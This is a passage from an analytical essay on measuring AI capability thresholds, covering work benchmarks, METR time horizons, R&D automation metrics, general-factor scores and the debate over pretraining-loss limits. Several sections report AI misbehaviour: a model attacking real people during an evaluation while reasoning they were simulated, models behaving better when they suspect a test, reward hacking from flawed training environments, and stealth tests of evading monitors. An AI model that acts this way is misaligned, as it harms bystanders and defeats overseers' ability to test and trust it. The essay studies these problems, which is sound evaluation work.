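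The objection is right about how people use the word "understands" and that a list of tests always leaves something out. But if the word is shorthand for carry-over, a developer can specify which kinds of work the model must handle, how often it may fail, and how unfamiliar the cases will be. Evaluators could then agree on what they were looking for even if they disagreed about the evidence.

The shorthand is also much safer with people than with models. The teacher can set ten exercises and trust the result because generations of pupils have misunderstood fractions in the same few ways. It is disputed whether ten exercises are enough for a model. Suppose a model defines a slant rhyme perfectly, recognises three examples out of four and can write one only 60% of the time. Some evaluators would say that it understands slant rhymes and others would say that it doesn't. Neither group would be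 mistaken about the model, since they could all agree on the percentages.

A developer can make its task list more complete by having people outside the testing team choose new assignments from real work after training has finished. Some doubt will remain about cases that nobody thought to include, and evidence about how the model produces its answers can help reduce it. If researchers could show that a model keeps track of every disk in the Tower of Hanoi, they would have a reason to expect success on puzzles larger than any they had tried. They could include this evidence in the written argument about whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making understanding a condition of crossing it.

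## Whether test scores show that a model can replace a worker

Developers can rarely test a task-substitution threshold by replacing workers with the model, so they rely heavily on tests of individual tasks. A score on such a test can be accurate even when the model is far from able to do the whole job.

Suppose a project takes an engineer 100 hours, 70 of them on tasks like those in a test. An automated grader passes the model on 80% of the test, but experienced engineers would accept only 65% of the same work. The model doesn't flag its mistakes, so the engineer spends 14 hours checking everything and another 24.5 redoing the failures. The other 30 hours, spent on meetings, choosing experiments and tracking down undocumented problems, don't change, so the project now takes 68.5 hours.

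A model that scores 80% therefore saves less than a third of the engineer's time, not counting the cost of running the model. With its help, seven engineers could do the work of ten, so the company might employ fewer engineers, but the model could not do any one engineer's whole job.

### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to measure how well models do professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, and supplied the files a worker would need. Other professionals in the same field compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's work or call it a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December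 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 83% in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, gives a very different impression. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the projects' combined value at $144,000, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the work at more than 6,000 hours, an average of $600 and more than 25 hours per project. Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

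GPT-5.2 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects by this measure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%. Progress was fast, since the best score less than eight months earlier had been 2.5%, but Fable 5 still failed at more than four in five projects.

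Both tests compare models with paid professionals, yet the same model scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The Index's freelance projects are longer than typical GDPval tasks, but length is probably not the main reason for the gap, because models did no worse on the projects that had taken people more time. The kind of work seems to matter more. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or spreadsheet, whereas a freelance project might require a 3D model, realistic images and a floor plan with correct measurements. One bad file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. When GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, it made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been rendered from was malformed.

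GDPval also gives the model clear instructions and the right files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which files are out of date. The score doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, either. If a model saves a firm $400 on each task but makes a $30,000 mistake on one task in fifty, the firm loses $200 per task on average, however often graders prefer the model's work.

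The Remote Labor Index is also biased, because few companies employ anyone to do a mixture of jewellery design, animation and architecture. A model could fail most of these projects and still be an excellent research engineer. But poor elicitation is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its work.

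Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent all of that every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), or 1.6 times the average freelance price. Anthropic's threshold for research staff allows five times the human cost, so a similar ratio for research work would be within the limit. But the model failed on the other 84% of the projects and might not be able to do them at any price. To assess whether it can replace workers, a developer needs to know the cost of finishing all the work, including whatever people must do when the model fails.

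Some employers have tried models on their own work. In late 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In Epoch AI's earlier *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried AI on parts of one job. Claude Code built a working web interface for an economic model, but factual errors and missing parts made it unusable.

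An employer knows what good work looks like on its own tasks and which details matter, so testing a model on those tasks comes closer to what a replacement threshold requires. But Epoch is small, and its tasks may be harder or easier for a model than those at an AI developer.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the professionals took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. Task length means the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish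 a two-hour task in a few minutes.

Most employers want better than a 50% chance of success. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only about 15 minutes at 80%, and that real work often requires 95% or more. On a logistic curve through those two points, the odds of success are 60/t, where t is the number of minutes a person needs for the task. A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1, so t is about three minutes. That figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

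Repeated attempts make up for unreliability only on some tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also warns that its human completion times come from people new to the project, like freelancers or new hires. Someone who already knew the code would usually be quicker. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day, even in software. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

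The measurements became less precise as models improved. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was describing all its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, so a "week-long" task may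 take people considerably more or less than a week.

Faisal also reports a calculation by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published on their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, Naam estimated time horizons for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from METR's chart were roughly five hours and eleven hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Some of that gap may come from employees giving vague instructions or handing over unusually awkward tasks. Even so, if a threshold relied only on time horizons, whether a model crossed it could depend heavily on whose tasks the developer used.

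### Checkable work and judgment

A program can check the answers to METR's older tasks, which makes testing quick, but employers reject plenty of work that would pass such a check. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems. They objected that the code was poor or broke their projects' conventions.

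Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, has tried to build those standards into a benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Experienced maintainers wrote the criteria for an acceptable change. A solution gets zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%.

The previous version of the benchmark showed a smaller gap between the two models. Grok 4.7 scored 47.6% on it, seven points behind Opus 5.5. On the new version, where the sample solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, Grok scored 28.6% and the gap grew to 17 points. A developer that used the easier test to set an alert threshold might have thought the two models were nearly equal.

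Tests of AI research have the same problem. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is part of research, and a model that couldn't do it would be far from replacing a research staff. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a question, design an experiment or decide whether a result is worth publishing, because someone else has already done that work.

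In November, METR tested some of this missing judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a sign of progress because models a year earlier had been clearly below it. With only a few such tasks, it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them.

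Anthropic has tested smaller decisions by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Disagreeing with a researcher isn't always a mistake, so Claude's choices could be better or worse than these figures suggest. The comparison also doesn't test the harder judgment of whether a project is still worth pursuing after three months of disappointing results.

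### What developers measure on their own work

AI developers can avoid some of these problems by studying the tasks their researchers give to AI every day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures from November. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

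Success rates differed greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. For an engineer who did equal amounts of both, the average would be 52%, which is 27 percentage points too low for the monitoring and 27 too high for the coding.

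OpenAI produced these estimates itself. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the published rates excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Excluding those cases could skew the rates substantially. If agents clearly succeeded at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly failed at 40, and the other 20 outcomes were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%. OpenAI updated its methods for the November comparison.

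The success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't measure how much of the job an agent can do. Researchers presumably don't delegate work they expect an agent to ruin, which raises the rate, but they may delegate harder work as agents improve, which lowers it. OpenAI cautions that the rise since March doesn't measure the change in ability alone, because people may have changed what they assigned.

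In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An assistant can rely on such help, but a replacement would have to complete the same work without it.

Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of all its AI research and development work that Claude leads. In September 2026, the company estimated that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used for this estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length, comparing it with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show which company has automated more.

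Both companies relied on AI to assess AI, and an experiment with the Remote Labor Index shows how this can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It then adjusted the judge until its average acceptance rate for four older models was about 3%, close to the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge accepted 18.8% of the projects by the newer Opus 4.8, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%.

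The judge put the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated how much Opus 4.8 improved on the older models, so its trend was unreliable as well as its exact scores. According to human graders, Opus 4.8 did 2.5 times as well as the older models, whereas the judge's figures implied that it did about six times as well. If Anthropic's raters had a similar weakness, the rise from under 1% to 26% would overstate the change.

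Grading code is probably easier than grading 3D models. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt about automated grading by having people who don't know the AI grader's verdict grade a random sample of the same tasks, and by repeating this for each new model.

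### The bottleneck calculation

Even an accurate share of automated work has to be converted into a speedup to show how much faster research is going. By the formula used earlier for partial automation, making a share p of the work instant speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). For Anthropic's 26%, the maximum is 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times the old pace.

A task done by AI still takes some time, because somebody has to explain it and check the result. If the automated tasks used to take up a fraction p of the total working time, and each still takes a fraction c of its old time, the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − p + cp).

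| Share of the work that AI takes over | No time left (c = 0) | A fifth of the old time left (c = 0.2) | Half the old time left (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.67 times | 1.33 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times | 2 times |

Checking AI's output has little effect on overall speed while AI does a quarter of the work, but it becomes the main bottleneck once AI does nearly all of it. When AI does 99%, the work goes about five times faster if people spend a fifth of the original time on checks, and a hundred times faster if they don't check at all. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to drop the checks when they matter most for safety.

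The calculation assumes that p measures hours under the old way of working, and other measures can give absurd results. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Counting agent time as equal to human time would put the agents' share at 76% and the speed-up at about four. OpenAI makes no such claim, and says that the overall pace of progress will probably rise more slowly than measures like these.

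The formula also assumes that people can use the time they save on the work that remains. If the model takes over the coding but the company's programmers can't choose experiments, work may still be delayed until the few people who can are available. Waiting for chips also limits the speedup. If 40 of the 100 days are spent running experiments and AI instantly does 26% of the work that takes up the other 60, the project goes only about 1.18 times as fast.

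Real gains may also be larger than the formula gives, because AI can help with work it doesn't lead. If Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work and made people 1.5 times as fast at the rest, research would go about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.74 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2). Better ideas would add more, since a researcher who chooses a good experiment instead of a bad one saves both labour and chips. People can also try things that used to be too expensive, which wouldn't appear in a list of the old work.

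So the 26% figure doesn't show whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. In August, the company believed its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated the pace at about twice the earlier one, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That range includes both the simple formula's 1.35 and much larger speedups.

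Researchers can directly measure how much AI helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. If tasks like this filled a fifth of a project and nothing else changed, the project would go about 1.1 times as fast (1/(0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 1.8)). The pilot used only one task, which had an easily measured goal. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

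OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. EconoTimes reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents could lose 40% of its people and still do as well as the full team without agents, the agents would be making each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). But the trade was hypothetical, and people are not very good at estimating how much a tool helps them.

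### From more code to better models

A company can write code much faster without finishing many more products. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the work behind each software release, and AI makes it three times as fast. The other 60% could include deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems for users. If that work takes as long as before, the company can release software only about 1.4 times as often.

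AI research has a similar chain from code to experiments to better models. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown considerably. More experiments lead to a better model only if some of them test good ideas and the company acts on the results.

Organisations are also slow to change how they work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because contracts, regulations or a cautious manager may lead a bank to keep its analysts for years after a model could do their work.

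Anthropic's threshold covers models that "would be able to" replace the research staff, so delays of that kind shouldn't count. A committee that meets only once a month doesn't make a model less capable. But some of what looks like organisational delay is work the research staff does, such as persuading a colleague to share chips or noticing that two teams are solving the same problem. A replacement would have to do that work too, and none of these benchmarks tests it.

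A developer could test this more directly by giving its models a complete research project for a month. People would set the goal and budget and keep the safety monitoring running, while the models would choose the experiments, allocate the chips and decide when to abandon an idea. Researchers from another team could then compare the result with a similar project run by people, without knowing which was which. One success would not show that the models could replace the whole staff, but the developer could learn from a failure which part of the job still needed people, provided it had given the models the same tools and computing time that its researchers get.

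## Whether mental abilities and general intelligence can be measured well enough

A developer can check a test of work against the work itself, by giving a model a real project and comparing the result with what the developer's staff would have produced. It can't check a test of memory or reasoning this way, because nobody can observe these abilities except through more tests. Psychologists therefore establish construct validity indirectly, by checking whether a test's scores correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities, and whether they predict outcomes outside testing, such as school grades.

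Nearly all of that evidence comes from people. In one common test of working memory, an examiner reads out digits and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven. The test is useful because people who remember more digits also tend to be better at following long instructions and doing sums in their heads. A language model can repeat thousands of digits, since they stay in its input while it writes, but it may lose track halfway through a project of which approaches it has ruled out. Its digit score is accurate, but may not predict how well it manages a project the way a person's score would.

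Vocabulary tests have a similar problem. They predict general intelligence well in people, partly because people who are good at working out what words mean learn more of them from the same amount of reading. A model trained on trillions of words would do well on these tests even if it were poor at this.

Psychologists compare two groups on a test only if the same score means the same ability in both, a condition called measurement invariance. They worry about this even when comparing people who merely speak different languages. The ten-part definition of AGI described earlier goes much further by comparing models with people on abilities from a theory of human cognition.

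Tests designed for models can also measure something other than what their names suggest. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post, argues that METR's time horizon has this problem because longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge and better problem-solving. The horizon therefore mixes persistence with programming skill. A model could double its horizon by learning more about machine learning, without becoming more persistent. Testers could separate the two by adding long but easy tasks and short but hard ones.

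### A general factor in benchmark scores

Psychologists use a general factor to summarise how people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models' benchmark scores by finding the first principal component, the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair among ten benchmarks had a correlation of r, this component would capture (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation. That is 10% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 73% if r is 0.7.

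*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor. It did not establish whether that factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning how much the models had learned. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the scores better than one.

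The best argument for calling the general factor "intelligence" is that it might predict how a model will do on tests that researchers didn't use to calculate it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tried both the general factor and ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers as a step in forecasting how well models would act as agents. It used the ratings for its final forecasts.

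The counterargument is that a general factor found in a mixed group of language models could largely reflect how much their developers spent on training. The models differ enormously in size, training data and release date, and a bigger training budget improves almost everything at once. Similarly, if someone tested every child in a primary school, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all correlate because older children have more of each, but nobody would conclude that one ability lay behind all three. Researchers could check this by comparing only models with similar budgets, as they would compare children of the same age.

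Developers already use a single score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), so a model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. The method lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it assumes that a single θ is enough to describe each model, which is doubtful given how uneven models' abilities are.

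The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0). Both ranges include 153, so nobody could say with any confidence whether either model was above or below a limit of 153. Anthropic's own version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

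A general score is still useful because it can show that a new model is better at all kinds of tasks. To serve as a capability threshold, it would have to predict dangers that nobody has tested for, and there is little evidence that it can.

### Testing situational awareness and stealth

Narrow abilities are easier to test, because testers can specify what counts as success. In a typical test of situational awareness, the model works in a simulated computer system where some fact about its own set-up affects how it should do the task. The testers record whether it finds and uses that fact. In a test of stealth, they give the model an ordinary job and a second, forbidden goal, and count how often it achieves the forbidden goal without a monitor noticing. Because the testers tell the model to pursue that goal, the result measures its ability but not its inclinations.

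Google DeepMind's sixteen tests are of this kind. When Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues ran them on the leading models of early 2025, none had a concerning level of either ability. That November, Google wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on other challenges were uneven, and it did about as well as its predecessor on stealth.

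The tests are much better at showing that a model is below a capability threshold than at showing that it has crossed one, since success in a simplified office may not carry over to a real company. Once models start to pass, the developer loses its evidence of safety and has to write harder tests or rely on safeguards.

If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a test, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 3% success rate is less reassuring for a model that does a million jobs a day than for one that someone uses ten times, although only a few of those million jobs would offer a real opportunity to do harm.

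### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

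Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of 500 trials, only the other 20 are informative, and it will misbehave in about four of them. The testers will report a rate of 0.8%. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave in 18% of that work, more than twenty times the reported rate.

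AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can mention that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. It might also mention this in nearly all of its ordinary work, in which case its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how often the same model suspects a test when there isn't one, which developers could estimate from their own usage records.

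Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

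That is sound advice, and it means that bad behaviour in a test counts against a model whether or not it suspected it was being tested, while good behaviour counts in its favour only to the extent that it would have behaved the same way unobserved. Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, since good results would fit either explanation.

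Evidence from inside a model might show whether its good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because a model can internally represent that it is being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Researchers can try to find the internal signal associated with this suspicion, suppress it, and run the test again. If behaviour gets worse, some of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion. If nothing changes, it is hard to know whether the behaviour was genuine or the researchers missed part of the signal.

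The same problem affects tests of work. A model might do less than it can, as noted in the case for cognitive criteria, or it might take more care than usual, leading the developer to overestimate how well it could replace anyone. Testers of work can easily address this by mixing real assignments in with the model's other work and assessing the results afterwards. Testers of stealth have no such easy remedy, because a test for misbehaviour needs a temptation, and a convenient temptation tends to make a situation look staged.

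### A limit on how smart AI may become

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would not depend on how a model behaves in tests of this kind. Developers should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold, under the proposal. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew.

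Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI does commit to the idea that some models should be delayed. But until someone sets a numerical limit, a developer can support the proposal without changing its plans.

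For the measurement, the essay relies on Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

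Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, about 2.15 here, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

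Predicting text well requires more than grammar. Being able to follow a proof or a program, for example, helps a model predict the last line of the proof or the next line of the program. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later methods as mostly ways of harnessing it. Some independent evidence supports using loss this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

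Loss has practical advantages too. Models don't reach a maximum score on it as they do on ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning. It might also indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it hasn't been trained to impress evaluators.

OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, which they can't have memorised from the internet. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the log-perplexity, or loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links a model at about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

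That range may not be far off. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. However, the new rate is based on a few recent models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) mentions a worry that the sudden acceleration is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, though he doubts it. He also notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

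A limit "relative to people" needs a human level to compare with, and loss gives a strange one. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues showed in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3. By that standard, AI passed people years ago, well before anyone would have called it superintelligent. The comparison therefore has to use the abilities that appear at each level of loss, which researchers have mostly discovered after training the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

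Altman and Brockman have a better anchor for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki similarly proposes that developers commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). People could apply that rule without deciding how smart humans are, but they would have to agree on what adequate monitoring is. AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

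### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

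| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

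This is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements". He has not said what they would be or how much they would count. If they had to catch every model like o3, the limit would depend mostly on them rather than on loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Changes to the final stage of pretraining, or to the format of the test text, can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. This could happen without any intent to cheat, since a team that gained nothing from a lower loss would drift towards methods that didn't produce one. By contrast, a developer that wanted to lower its capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, because customers pay for capable models rather than low loss.

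Outside evaluators working inside the company could limit gaming, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to host some. These evaluators could fix the measuring procedure in advance and ask about unexplained changes in training. They would find it harder to prove that a reasonable-looking choice of method had no ulterior purpose.

The third objection is that if developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. A mistake in one reward can teach a model to seek a higher score in ways its developer did not want, and Anthropic has linked flawed environments to some recent incidents.

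Kaplan supports this with misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining scored better. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have scored well partly because it recognised the test. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right given that it covers only four models from one company.

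OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. This is a strong reason to watch pretraining in particular. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the monitoring models, and that restricting pretraining but not reinforcement learning would be more dangerous overall. The published evidence is too thin to show which effect is larger, but it suggests that restricting either stage alone would be a mistake.

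Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Embedded evaluators would test internal models before release, and developers would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Each addition covers something that loss leaves out, but developers would also need a rule for when the measures disagree, which Kaplan's list does not include.

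### What one number can do

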